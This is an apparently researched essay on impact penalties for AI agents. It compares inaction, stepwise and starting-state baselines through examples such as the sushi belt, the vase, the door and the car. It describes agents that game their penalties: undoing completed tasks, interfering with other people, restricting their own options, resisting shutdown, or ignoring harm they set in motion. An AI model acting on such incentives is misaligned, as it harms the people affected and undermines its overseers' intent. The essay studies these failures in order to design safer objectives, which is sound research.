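Philosophers have long debated whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels argued that Jones behaves no better than Smith, and so killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If he is right, an agent that stands by while the child falls can't excuse itself by pointing to the baseline. Warren Quinn replied that it takes much stronger reasons to justify doing harm than to justify allowing it, although an unjustified case of either may be equally bad.

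One way to distinguish doing harm from allowing it closely resembles the inaction baseline. It holds that an agent does harm if the harm would not have occurred had the agent never existed, and otherwise merely allows it. Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. Had Franz stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The test therefore implies that Franz only allowed the death, which is plainly wrong. The inaction baseline has the same gap. If the agent eats the sushi just before it reaches the diner, the dish is gone in both the real and the simulated restaurant, so the penalty is zero unless the state description records who ate it.

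Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm as a loss compared with a default action, measured by a person's utility $U$ (how well off the outcome leaves her). In a deterministic setting,

$$\text{harm} = \max\big(0,\ U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\big), \qquad \text{benefit} = \max\big(0,\ U_{\text{actual}} - U_{\text{default}}\big).$$

The harm term has the same form as a truncated impact penalty, with a person's welfare in place of the agent's options. A harm-averse agent maximises $U - \lambda \cdot \text{harm}$. If being fed and being unhurt are each worth 1, then taking the sushi causes a harm of 1, while catching the child causes no harm and a benefit of 1. The default is to do nothing in both cases, so the difference comes from the utility function.

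In their medical example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent of patients survive. The first treatment harms nobody, but the second kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, and they make up 10 percent of all patients.

Another of their examples resembles the sushi problem. Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects a return of 100 dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed 10 dollars. An assistant that dislikes variation in the return never makes the trade, and if its aversion is strong enough, it cancels the investment to remove market fluctuations it did not cause. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return. Richens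 and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. To avoid this, an objective must compare outcomes with what would otherwise have happened.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to using a default action. A doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient with a very rare allergy has harmed her, but if the standard prescription is the default, a definition based on that default doesn't count this as harm. They use a default utility instead. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. Their test for causation allows other facts to be held fixed as they actually were. This handles cases like Franz's, because the fact that Hans tortured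 no one can be held fixed.

The moral judgment lies in the choice of default utility. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The two cases have the same causal structure and utilities and differ only in the default. Inaction can count as a cause, so if the default is that the child is unhurt, an agent that watches her fall harms her. Richens and colleagues would find no harm if the default action were to do nothing. The default utility comes close to the baseline that adamShimi asked for, one that includes a view of what people are entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it, and they regard disagreement over the choice as a feature of their account.

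An asymmetry between harms and benefits also has some support in philosophy. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. A truncated penalty has a similar asymmetry, since it penalizes the agent for losses but doesn't reward it for gains.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default-utility definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions. They add that it is too hard to compute except in simple models with few variables, so it can't be applied to their own model of drug doses, which vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues accept that it is generally hard to compute but expect this to matter little in practice, because the models people use to decide questions of harm will usually be small.

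## Which of the agent's own effects does each baseline miss?

An inaction baseline leaves the diner's meal out of the penalty because the meal also happens in the comparison world. The baseline excludes such events regardless of their cause. If the agent has set in motion an event that will now happen whatever the agent does, a comparison that starts after that point includes the event too, so the penalty misses the agent's own effect. How many such effects it misses depends mainly on when the comparison starts.

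### Effects that come later

The stepwise baseline is more likely than the other inaction baseline to miss the agent's own effects, because it restarts the comparison at every step. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. The actual world and the comparison world differ only at the step when the agent lets go, and the vase is still whole then. From the next step on, the vase is falling in both worlds, so its breaking counts as the default outcome.

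This case is less serious with a measure of lost options. If the agent can't catch the vase, it can no longer reach any state with an intact vase once it has let go, so relative reachability counts the loss immediately. The harder cases are effects that the agent could still stop. In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break when it reaches the end. Until then the agent can take it off again, so it has lost no options and the undiscounted penalty is zero. When the vase breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, so the agent gets no penalty for destroying it.

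The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what would happen after a given state if the agent did nothing. The designer runs one rollout from the current state and one from the baseline state, and penalizes the difference. The vase breaks only in the first rollout, so the agent is penalized for breaking it.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, the ninth in the pallet experiment. This is simple to compute, but it would miss a vase reaching the end of its belt after twelve steps.

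Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at every later step and give nearer steps more weight. Let $I^k(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ after $k$ noops, and let $V_x(s)$ be the value of state $s$ for some purpose $x$. For relative reachability, each $x$ is a state and $V_x(s)$ is its reachability from $s$. The rollout value and the penalty are

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big), \qquad d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t)\big).$$

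Here $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ is $\max(\cdot, 0)$ for the truncated version and the absolute value for the absolute version. In a deterministic environment, the agent doesn't need to simulate the whole future each time, because

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x\big(I(s)\big).$$

(The paper prints this with the factor $1-\gamma$ in front of both terms, which does not follow from the sum and is probably a slip.)

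Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, and $x$ is the state in which the vase stands safely on the floor. In the rollout from the current state, the undiscounted reachability of $x$ is 1 for two steps and 0 afterwards, so the rollout value is $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2$. In the rollout from the baseline state, the reachability is always 1, so the rollout value is 1. The difference is $\gamma^2$, or 0.81 for $\gamma = 0.9$. A loss $m$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^m$. Even with $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss 100 steps ahead counts for 37 percent of an immediate one, and a loss 500 steps ahead for less than 1 percent. Rollouts therefore cover delayed effects only up to a horizon, with a gradual cutoff in this version and a sharp one in the single-step version.

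### A door the agent has already opened

With rollouts, the penalty for a delayed effect applies when the agent takes the action that sets the effect in motion. This works if the agent does not need to take that action, as with dropping a vase, but not if the task requires the action and the harm depends on what the agent does afterwards.

Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that has to go to the store. It must open the door to leave the house. If it then does nothing, the door stays open, and the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door before it walks on.

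This example counts a broken vase as a deviation of 1 and leaves out discounting and everything else in the house. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, opening the door incurs a penalty of 1, because the vase breaks in the rollout from the open door but survives in the rollout from the closed one. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. If it walks on, the vase breaks in both rollouts, so there is no further penalty. If it closes the door, the vase survives in the actual world but breaks in the baseline. The truncated penalty adds nothing for this improvement, and the absolute penalty adds another 1.

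| Penalty | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, truncated | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, absolute | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Initial inaction, counted on arrival at the store | 1 | 0 |

The truncated version gives the agent no reason to close the door, so the agent leaves it open if closing it takes any time. The absolute version gives the agent a reason to leave the door open. A larger $\beta$ doesn't make the agent close the door. If the store is worth $r$ points, the agent with the truncated penalty gets $r - \beta$ whether or not it closes the door, so it stays at home when $\beta$ exceeds $r$ and otherwise goes out and leaves the door open. In the initial inaction baseline, the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays intact, so closing the door avoids the whole penalty.

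Refunding the penalty when the agent closes the door would bring back the interference incentive. The designer could give this refund by letting $f$ be negative when the agent's state is better than the baseline, and the total here would be correct, $1 - 1 = 0$. But the formula has no term for who caused the danger, so it would also reward an agent for taking the sushi off the belt, which leaves the agent with more options than the baseline.

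Krakovna gives a second example, in which a car is rewarded for driving along a straight road from A to B. Once it has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent does something. Ahead is a red light with a pedestrian crossing. When the agent accelerates, the rollout shows the car hitting the pedestrian, so the agent receives the penalty then, whether or not it later stops. After that, running the red light is the default and incurs no penalty, while braking departs from the default and probably incurs one. The agent therefore drives on. With the initial inaction baseline, the comparison is to a car still parked at A and an unhurt pedestrian, so the agent has a reason to stop.

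adamShimi had this car in mind when he proposed the current-state baseline, since killing someone is a larger change than braking. He thought the answer was less clear for the door, and that baseline has the shutdown and sushi problems described earlier.

The 2020 experiments included neither example, so the case against the stepwise baseline rests on this reasoning. It is simple enough to be convincing for an agent that optimizes its reward exactly. It is unclear how often real tasks have this structure, but opening a door and starting a car are ordinary steps.

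### Undoing the task

The initial inaction baseline counts the door's effect because its comparison starts before the agent has done anything. For the same reason, it also counts the effects of the task itself, so it can reward the agent for undoing them, which is called offsetting.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase on a conveyor belt that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. In the initial inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an agent that has rescued it can keep incurring a penalty for the difference. The agent can avoid this by collecting the 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt. Every absolute version of the penalty produced that behaviour, as did the discounted versions of unreachability and truncated relative reachability. The undiscounted, truncated versions did not, because taking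 the vase off is reversible and incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to undo. Discounted attainable utility with truncation sometimes avoided it, which the researchers attributed to incomplete training. The starting-state and stepwise baselines passed with every measure, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1.

Krakovna had earlier called this behaviour "overcompensation". In a passage that *Worrying about the Vase* quotes, she blamed a symmetrical measure that penalizes saving a vase as much as breaking one. A comment on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* adds that the initial inaction baseline also contributes, because it can penalize the same action repeatedly. The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by reversing the action later.

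Whether the agent should undo something depends on why it did it. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, and side effects such as strangers walking into the house are not part of the task, whereas rescuing the vase is the task itself. Lindner and colleagues generalize that undoing is desirable for states that are instrumental to the task, but not for the consequences of completing it. They trace the undesirable kind of undoing to how designers write rewards. A designer rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, but not the many consequences that made the task worth doing. Because those consequences have a reward of zero, nothing counteracts the penalty on them.

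Vika suggests that the starting-state baseline avoids this conflict but gives the agent an incentive to interfere. It does avoid the conflict in the conveyor belt example, where the vase was intact at the start, but not in general. In a room where only the agent moves anything, the starting-state and initial inaction baselines are identical, so an agent rewarded once for carrying a box to the far wall can reduce its penalty by carrying it back.

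*Low impact agency*, the 2023 review, adds no result of its own on this question, but it describes one. In Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, the penalty at each step is the change in the agent's distance from the baseline. If $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$, the discounted total over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0.$$

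Every term in between cancels, and $d_0$ is zero if the agent starts at the baseline, so the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, as *All's Well That Ends Well* proves. An agent that opens a door and closes it again ends up with no penalty for it. With the initial inaction baseline, the same is true of an agent that rescues the vase and then lets it break. The result removes the repeated penalties for temporary changes but does not distinguish between these two kinds of undoing. Griffin and colleagues report that their penalties prevented side effects in gridworlds while still letting the agent complete its task.

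### When doing nothing is harmful

Both inaction baselines can also miss immediate damage if doing nothing would be worse. Krakovna and colleagues again use the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the agent stopped acting at any point. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the penalty doesn't count it, because the coffee would have been lost in the crash too.

Suppose an intact car is worth 10 units of options and a full cup of coffee is worth 1, and a crash destroys both. An agent that drives safely ends up 10 units ahead of the wreck if it spills the coffee and 11 ahead if it doesn't. A truncated penalty is zero either way. An absolute penalty is 10 with the spill and 11 without it, so the agent lowers its penalty by spilling the coffee. If the designer adds rollouts, the simulated car crashes soon after either action, so the coffee is lost in both simulations.

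The problem is worse for the stepwise baseline, because the agent may be in the middle of something dangerous at any step. The initial inaction baseline is safe if the car starts parked, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails in the same way if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed. A cleaning robot can stop safely at almost any time, but a system that needs continuous control can't. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard this as an open problem that researchers have to solve before using impact penalties for such tasks.

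### Proposed repairs

The simplest proposal, from Krakovna and colleagues, keeps the initial inaction baseline and changes the task reward so that the agent is rewarded in every state where the task remains complete. In the conveyor-belt example, the agent would get 1 point for each step on which the vase is intact. Putting the vase back then loses 1 point per step and avoids a penalty of $\beta d$, so the agent leaves the vase alone as long as $\beta d$ is below 1. They argue that a designer can be expected to say what counts as the task being done, but not to list everything the agent should not do.

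Lindner and colleagues have three objections:

- A state in which the task is complete can still have bad side effects. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue such states and accept the damage.
- Many tasks have no point at which they are complete. The chemical plant, for example, earns its reward continuously from production.
- The continuing reward strengthens the agent's reason to avoid shutdown, as described earlier.

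The first objection is about the size of the reward, so careful tuning might help. The second limits the method to certain tasks. The third seems the most serious, because the initial inaction baseline with a truncated penalty already failed the off-switch test.

Vika offers a different fix for designers who can't write such a reward. Whenever the agent earns a task reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the current state and runs forward with noops. This gives the right result in both examples. The agent earns its 50 points when it takes the vase off the belt, so the new baseline has the vase safely on the floor, and putting it back would incur a penalty. In the store example, the agent earns its only reward on arrival, so until then the baseline still has the door closed, and the agent has a reason to close it.

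The repair depends on the timing of the rewards. Designers often add small rewards for progress, called shaping rewards, to speed up learning. If the agent got one for stepping outside, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the broken vase would be the default again. Krakovna therefore assumes no shaping rewards. She also adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, because an agent could otherwise drop a vase and collect its reward before the vase hits the ground. Rollouts would not solve the shaping-reward problem, however. The agent would get the penalty for the vase at the restart and, as with the stepwise baseline, would then have no reason to close the door.

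*Low impact agency* suggests a compromise based on time. The agent chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps and compares the result with doing nothing for the same $\tau$ steps. It has a reason to undo its effects within this window, so it closes the door, but it has no reason to reverse anything older. This is useful because people may have built on old changes. If a robot moved a fence last year and a neighbour has since planted a hedge along it, moving the fence back would do more harm than leaving it. However, the agent may still undo its task within the window, and the penalty misses any effect that appears after the window closes.

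Other proposals replace the noop itself. Lindner and colleagues criticize rollouts in which the agent acts once and then does nothing, because many actions make sense only as part of a series. For instance, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the simulation makes it stop acting in mid-air. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next, for example by using its current policy.

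In the door example, this repair works only if the agent sticks to its plan. With the repair, an agent that plans to close the door incurs no penalty for opening it, because the vase survives in the simulation. Under the truncated version, its total penalty is 0, compared with 1 for an agent that plans to leave the door open. But once the agent is outside, the default is still that the vase breaks. If it reconsidered its plan then, it would leave the door open, because that adds no penalty and saves a step. The repair therefore needs an agent that commits to a whole policy in advance, or a penalty that also covers breaking the commitment.

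Turner's suggestion of using a simple trained policy as the default would deal with this if the policy has learned to close doors. The vase would then survive in the baseline, so the agent would incur a penalty of 1 for leaving the door open and 0 for closing it. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner describes the resulting agent as improving on the simple policy. But the penalty leaves out any harm the simple policy does routinely. If the policy learned from people who leave doors open, the agent will also leave them open, without penalty.

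Finally, Lindner and colleagues propose to separate the two kinds of undoing with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. Anything downstream of the goal is a consequence of the task, and the agent should not undo it. The vase being intact is downstream of taking it off the belt. The open door is upstream of being at the store, so the agent may close it. This captures the distinction better than the other repairs do, but it requires a causal graph of the environment and a task with a definite goal. Lindner and colleagues leave other tasks as an open question and present the idea as a direction for research, without an implementation.

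### Penalties that depend on the history

The stepwise baseline is popular partly because it can be computed from the previous state alone, however the agent got there. A reward that depends only on the current step has the Markov property, which standard reinforcement learning methods assume. A tabular Q-learner's estimates, for example, make no sense if the same state can bring different penalties at different times.

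The initial inaction baseline lacks this property, as Vika notes, because the agent has to know how many steps have passed. Suppose the agent is holding the vase from the conveyor belt. If it had done nothing, the vase would still have been on the belt at step 2 but broken at step 10, so the same state gets two different penalties. Adding a clock to the state would solve this, but it multiplies the number of states the agent has to learn about. The starting-state baseline never changes, so it doesn't have this problem.

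Krakovna proposes two ways of restoring the property. The first is to pick one state at random from the inaction rollout and use it as the baseline for the whole episode. This seems to bring back some of the interference incentive. If the diner eats the sushi at step 3 and the designer picks from the first ten steps with equal probability, the sushi is still uneaten in the chosen state two times out of ten. In those cases, the baseline includes the sushi even after the diner would have eaten it, so the agent gains by taking the dish.

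Krakovna's second proposal is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout. A commenter objected that this penalty depends on the agent's complete policy, so it is hardly easier to use with standard methods. Krakovna replied that the designer could choose a random number $N$, run both policies for $N$ steps and compare the resulting states. She conceded that this requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout only requires predicting what happens when the agent does nothing. She concluded that a Markovian version of the initial inaction baseline can meet all the requirements, but this seems optimistic given the objections to both proposals, and it also assumes a task reward that prevents the agent from undoing its task.

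### Paying to limit one's own options

Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in his July 2020 post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Such an agent wastes reward, and others could exploit it.

In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty is attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, reaching a red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps. It starts 7 squares from the red button, its farthest point, and passes within 3. A detour of 46 steps stays at least 7 squares away. The robot never wants to press the red button, but walking past it changes how well the robot could pursue that goal. With a discount of 0.95, chosen here for illustration, a red button worth 1 point is worth 0.86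 from 3 squares away and 0.70 from 7. The robot is penalized for this difference. The discount would leave the blue button with only 9 percent of its value on the detour, compared with 66 percent on the direct route.

Armstrong then lets the robot block itself from moving south for a number of turns. It incurs one penalty for the options it gives up. After that, it can't reach the red button soon from anywhere on the direct route, so it walks to the blue button without any further penalty. In his example, this is better than either route, and the robot has restricted only actions it was never going to take.

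His argument covers all three baselines. With the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, the comparison robot stays 7 steps from the red button, so the real robot benefits if it can make sure that it could not reach the button in fewer than 7 steps. For these two baselines, this benefit depends on the absolute version of the penalty, because the robot's access to the red button only increases on the direct route, and a truncated penalty ignores increases.

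The inconsistency appears with every baseline, so something else must cause it. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do next, so the agent can change its penalty by changing what it is able to do. A measure of distance between descriptions would not reward the agent for blocking itself in this way. One commenter on the post pointed out that the incentive is sometimes useful, because an agent that would otherwise gain general power might give something up to gain only a narrow kind. That is a fair point, but the designer has no control over which options the agent gives up.

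The table compares the three baselines on the problems that depend on the choice of baseline. Its entries hold for deterministic environments, and those on offsetting also require a measure that penalizes reversible changes.

| | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Rewards the agent for stopping events it did not cause | No incentive | No incentive |
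| Offsetting | Rewards closing the door, but can also reward undoing the task | Rewards closing the door, but also undoing the task | Rewards neither |
| Delayed effects | Penalty applies when they happen, if the episode is still running | Penalty applies when they happen, if the episode is still running | Misses them without rollouts; with rollouts, the penalty comes in advance and remains even if the agent prevents the harm |
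| Unsafe defaults | Not affected, because it uses no default | Hides harm if the agent starts in a situation where inaction is dangerous | Hides harm whenever inaction is dangerous |
| Markov property | Yes | No | Yes |

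## What happens when the environment is random or chaotic?

An inaction baseline removes the interference incentive because the diner eats the sushi in both the comparison world and the real one. If chance decides whether an event happens, it may happen in one world and not the other, and the agent then receives a penalty for bad luck. Proposition 2 covers only deterministic environments, and an appendix to the 2020 paper explains what goes wrong in random ones.

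### A vase that breaks one time in ten

Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent whose baseline policy is to stay in one place in a room. A person walks in, and 10 percent of the time she knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop her in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90 percent.

Suppose that an intact vase adds 1 to the value of the room and a broken vase adds nothing. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in 90 percent of futures, so a baseline that averages over all the futures in which the agent does nothing has a value of 0.9. The room falls 0.9 short of this baseline whether the person or the agent breaks the vase, so the penalty is the same and the agent has a reason to stop the person. Doing nothing gives the agent a 10 percent chance of a 0.9 penalty, or 0.09 on average, which it can avoid by keeping her out of the room.

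The designer could instead simulate a single future in which the agent does nothing, with its own random events. The agent then receives a penalty of 1 whenever the real vase breaks and the simulated one survives, which happens with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The average penalty is the same, so the agent's incentive is also the same.

If the person breaks the vase with probability $p$, a truncated penalty gives the agent an incentive of $p(1-p)$ to stop her. This incentive is zero for an event that is certain, like the meal at the end of the sushi belt, and largest for an event with a 50% chance of happening.

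An absolute penalty also counts gains, so the average penalty is now $2p(1-p)$ for doing nothing, $p$ for keeping the person out, and $1-p$ for breaking the vase. With $p = 0.1$, these are 0.18, 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent still does best by keeping her out. With $p = 0.9$, they are 0.18, 0.9 and 0.1, so it does best by breaking the vase before she arrives. In both cases, the agent lowers its average penalty by making the more likely outcome certain.

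### A reference agent with its own luck

The future-task reward has the same problem. It gives credit only for tasks that the reference agent can also complete, and in Krakovna and colleagues' algorithm, the two agents' worlds develop independently.

Suppose a future task needs an intact vase, and we ignore discounting and $\beta$. If our agent does nothing, its vase and the reference agent's each survive with probability 0.9. Both survive with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which is the value of the task. If our agent keeps the person out, only the reference agent's vase is at risk, so the value is 0.9. The agent gains 0.09 by interfering, the same amount as under the truncated penalty.

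With shared randomness, the person stumbles in both worlds or in neither, so the two vases survive in the same 90 percent of cases. The task is worth 0.9 whether or not the agent keeps her out.

### Conditioning on the random seed

Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest refining the definition of an interference incentive. A simulator produces its random events from a starting number, the random seed, so fixing the seed fixes every random event. Under the refined definition, an auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if, with the seed held fixed, some other policy does better than the baseline policy from the start. The designer wants, for every seed $\omega$ and every policy $\pi$,

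$$W_\pi(s_0 \mid \omega) \leq W_{\pi'}(s_0 \mid \omega).$$

The agent doesn't know the seed when it acts, but if the default is at least as good for every seed, it is also at least as good on average. The earlier proof should apply to each seed, as long as the simulated future tasks share the same randomness.

The table gives the average penalty in the vase example.

| Comparison world | Version | Do nothing | Keep the person out | Break the vase |
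|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average future, or one with its own luck | Truncated | 0.09 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average future, or one with its own luck | Absolute | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Same seed | Truncated | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Same seed | Absolute | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With the same seed, the agent gets no penalty when the person breaks the vase. When the agent breaks the vase, the penalty is 1 if the vase would otherwise have survived and 0 if the person would have broken it anyway. The last two rows match the results for the sushi belt.

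### Keeping luck the same

Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to implement this outside simulated environments. Even in a simulator it takes some care. *WhatIf*, a proposal for robot planning by Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), would copy a simulated state and run it again with a different action and a matched seed. But *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that using one seed for a whole program does not guarantee the same random events. Two agents that call the random number generator a different number of times leave it in different states. In the vase example, an agent that uses one extra random number could change whether the person stumbles. Giving the agent and the environment separate sources of randomness fixes this problem.

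The designer still has to decide what counts as the same luck. If the agent stands in the doorway and delays the person by one step, the simulator could use the random number for her original arrival time or the one for the later time, and she might stumble under one rule but not the other.

The real world has no seed to copy, but the hidden variables in a structural causal model can play the same part. Researchers on causal inference use these models, which treat each outcome as a fixed function of its observed causes and some hidden background variables. To find out what would have happened under another action, they infer the hidden variables from what was observed, change the action, and predict the outcome with the hidden variables held fixed. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) applies this procedure to the kind of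 model used in reinforcement learning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that the background must stay fixed because otherwise the difference between two simulations no longer shows the effect of the decision.

The procedure gives the right penalties in the vase example. If the agent sees the person stumble and break the vase, it infers the stumble, replays the scene with itself standing still, and finds the vase broken in the replay too, so the penalty is 0. If she walks through safely and the agent then breaks the vase, the vase survives in the replay and the penalty is 1. If the agent keeps her out, it never learns whether she would have stumbled, so it has to use the original 10 percent chance, which gives the same averages as the last two rows of the table.

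### What data can't settle

All this assumes that the agent knows how the hidden variables work, which it can't learn from observation alone. Yang and colleagues prove this with a small example. In one model, two actions both lead to the outcome $U$, a random number with a normal distribution centred on zero. In the other, the first action leads to $U$ and the second to $-U$. Each action produces the same distribution of outcomes in both models, so the agent can't distinguish them with any amount of ordinary data. Yet switching from the first action to the second leaves the outcome unchanged in the first model and changes it by $-2U$ in the other.

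Suppose the agent vacuums the far end of the room while the person walks through, and in past records 10 percent of vases break with or without the vacuuming. The vacuuming may have no effect on anyone, or the noise may startle some people who would have been steady and alert an equal number who would have stumbled. The share of visits in which the agent breaks a vase that would have survived could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, and the average truncated penalty with shared luck anywhere from 0 to 0.1. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) makes the general point that such questions usually can't be answered without a fully specified causal model, including hidden factors.

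Recent work on learned world models (models that predict what follows an action) partly avoids this difficulty. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train agents with a counterfactual world model, which edits an observed history to show what another action would have led to. Their example is a planet with three suns that move chaotically. Someone who took shelter a day too late can ask whether sheltering a day earlier would have helped under the skies that actually occurred. This is easier than imagining new skies, which requires predicting the suns' motion.

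Training such a model directly requires pairs of histories with the same luck and different actions, which are often unavailable. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary image-generating world model on Chrome's dinosaur game. They worked out which random input would have produced each observed frame, then reran the model from that input with a different action. The edited frames kept the observed obstacles much better than fresh predictions, with a pixel error of 2.34 against 9.57. Agents trained with the edited histories hit 3.8 percent of obstacles, against 7.9 percent for agents trained with fresh predictions, although the 7.9 percent figure varied widely between runs.

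The dinosaur's actions don't affect which obstacles appear, so the game is an easy case for separating the agent's effects from the background. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same environment. This doesn't matter for their purpose, because their training signal is correct on average with any model that fits. The average impact penalty, however, can depend on which model is used. In the vacuuming example, two models that both fit the records give average penalties of 0 and 0.1, and only one of the models gives the agent a reason to stop people from walking through.

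For agents built on language models, the agent's own randomness is easier to handle than the environment's. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reproduces exactly how such an agent picks its words, but models the environment's response only approximately.

Yang and colleagues' planner comes closest to an impact penalty. It keeps its current plan unless a new one is better on average and rarely does worse when random events turn out the same way. If the current plan were to do nothing, this rule would resemble a limit on harmful side effects. They don't propose that use, and their paper describes planned experiments but reports no results.

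### When every action changes everything

Comparing futures with the same random outcomes does not help if the agent's own actions change everything that follows. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny disturbance grows until later states have almost nothing in common with what they would have been without it. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low impact, because everything an agent does or doesn't do physically affects the whole future.

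Lindner and colleagues argue that a chaotic environment gives the agent an incentive to do nothing. Every action makes the world very different from the inaction baseline and so receives a large penalty. Either the agent does nothing, or its designers set the penalty weight so low that the penalty no longer prevents side effects.

The earlier example of the robot and the vase shows how the useful range of $\beta$ disappears. The robot loses 2 points by walking around the vase, and it does so only if $\beta$ is above 4. Suppose its task is worth 50 points and any movement adds $C$ to the deviation through its effects on the weather. A robot that walks around the vase earns $48 - \beta C$. With $\beta$ above 4, this is positive only if $C$ is below 12. If $C$ is larger, a robot with $\beta$ above 4 stands still, and one with $\beta$ below 4 breaks the vase if it moves.

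A designer may not notice that no good penalty weight exists. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss starting with a very large weight, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the designer might take a million steps through the range where nothing happens, and that the next step might skip the safe range and reach dangerous behaviour. There may also be no safe range, because people could report and discuss the fact that the AI did something, and this could affect economic policy or the future development of AI.

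Lindner and colleagues distinguish between typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for most tasks, and atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. A large penalty for chaotic consequences does little harm if only atypical actions have them, but if moving has them, the penalty prevents the agent from doing most tasks.

The argument is theoretical, and how strong it is depends on how deviation is measured. A measure that compares descriptions of the world counts every storm that has shifted. Attainable utility counts a shifted storm only if the shift changes how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals. If those goals concern one room, the weather outside probably makes little difference.

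Chaos can also bring back the interference incentive once the agent has a task. Suppose the robot's first step changes the air and noise in the room enough to affect whether the person stumbles, while her chance of stumbling stays at 10 percent. Even though both worlds use the same seed, whether she stumbles in the real room is now unrelated to whether she stumbles in the comparison room. With the initial inaction baseline, the average truncated penalty for leaving her alone is 0.09 again, and the robot gains by keeping her out. The formal definition doesn't cover this case because, without a task, the robot would never have moved. The stepwise baseline avoids the problem by restarting the comparison from the real room at every step.

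### Why better prediction makes it worse

An agent's impact penalty doesn't include chaotic effects that the agent can't predict. Suppose each of 1,000 places has a 10 percent chance of a storm on a given day next month. An agent that can't forecast that far ahead assigns each place a 10 percent chance whether or not it moves its arm, so it predicts no difference. An agent with a perfect simulation of the atmosphere knows which places will have a storm if it moves its arm and which will if it doesn't. If the two patterns are independent, they differ in about $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 180$ places, and the penalty includes all of them.

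Armstrong and Levinstein consider the agent's limits helpful, because poor prediction brings the two probabilities closer together and so separates small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. Lindner and colleagues point out that this benefit disappears as agents improve. Making agents worse at prediction is not a good remedy, because they need prediction to avoid side effects such as knocking over a vase.

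Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he has apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't consider this high impact, because any number of small things could have swung such an election. They would count only changes that one could have predicted.

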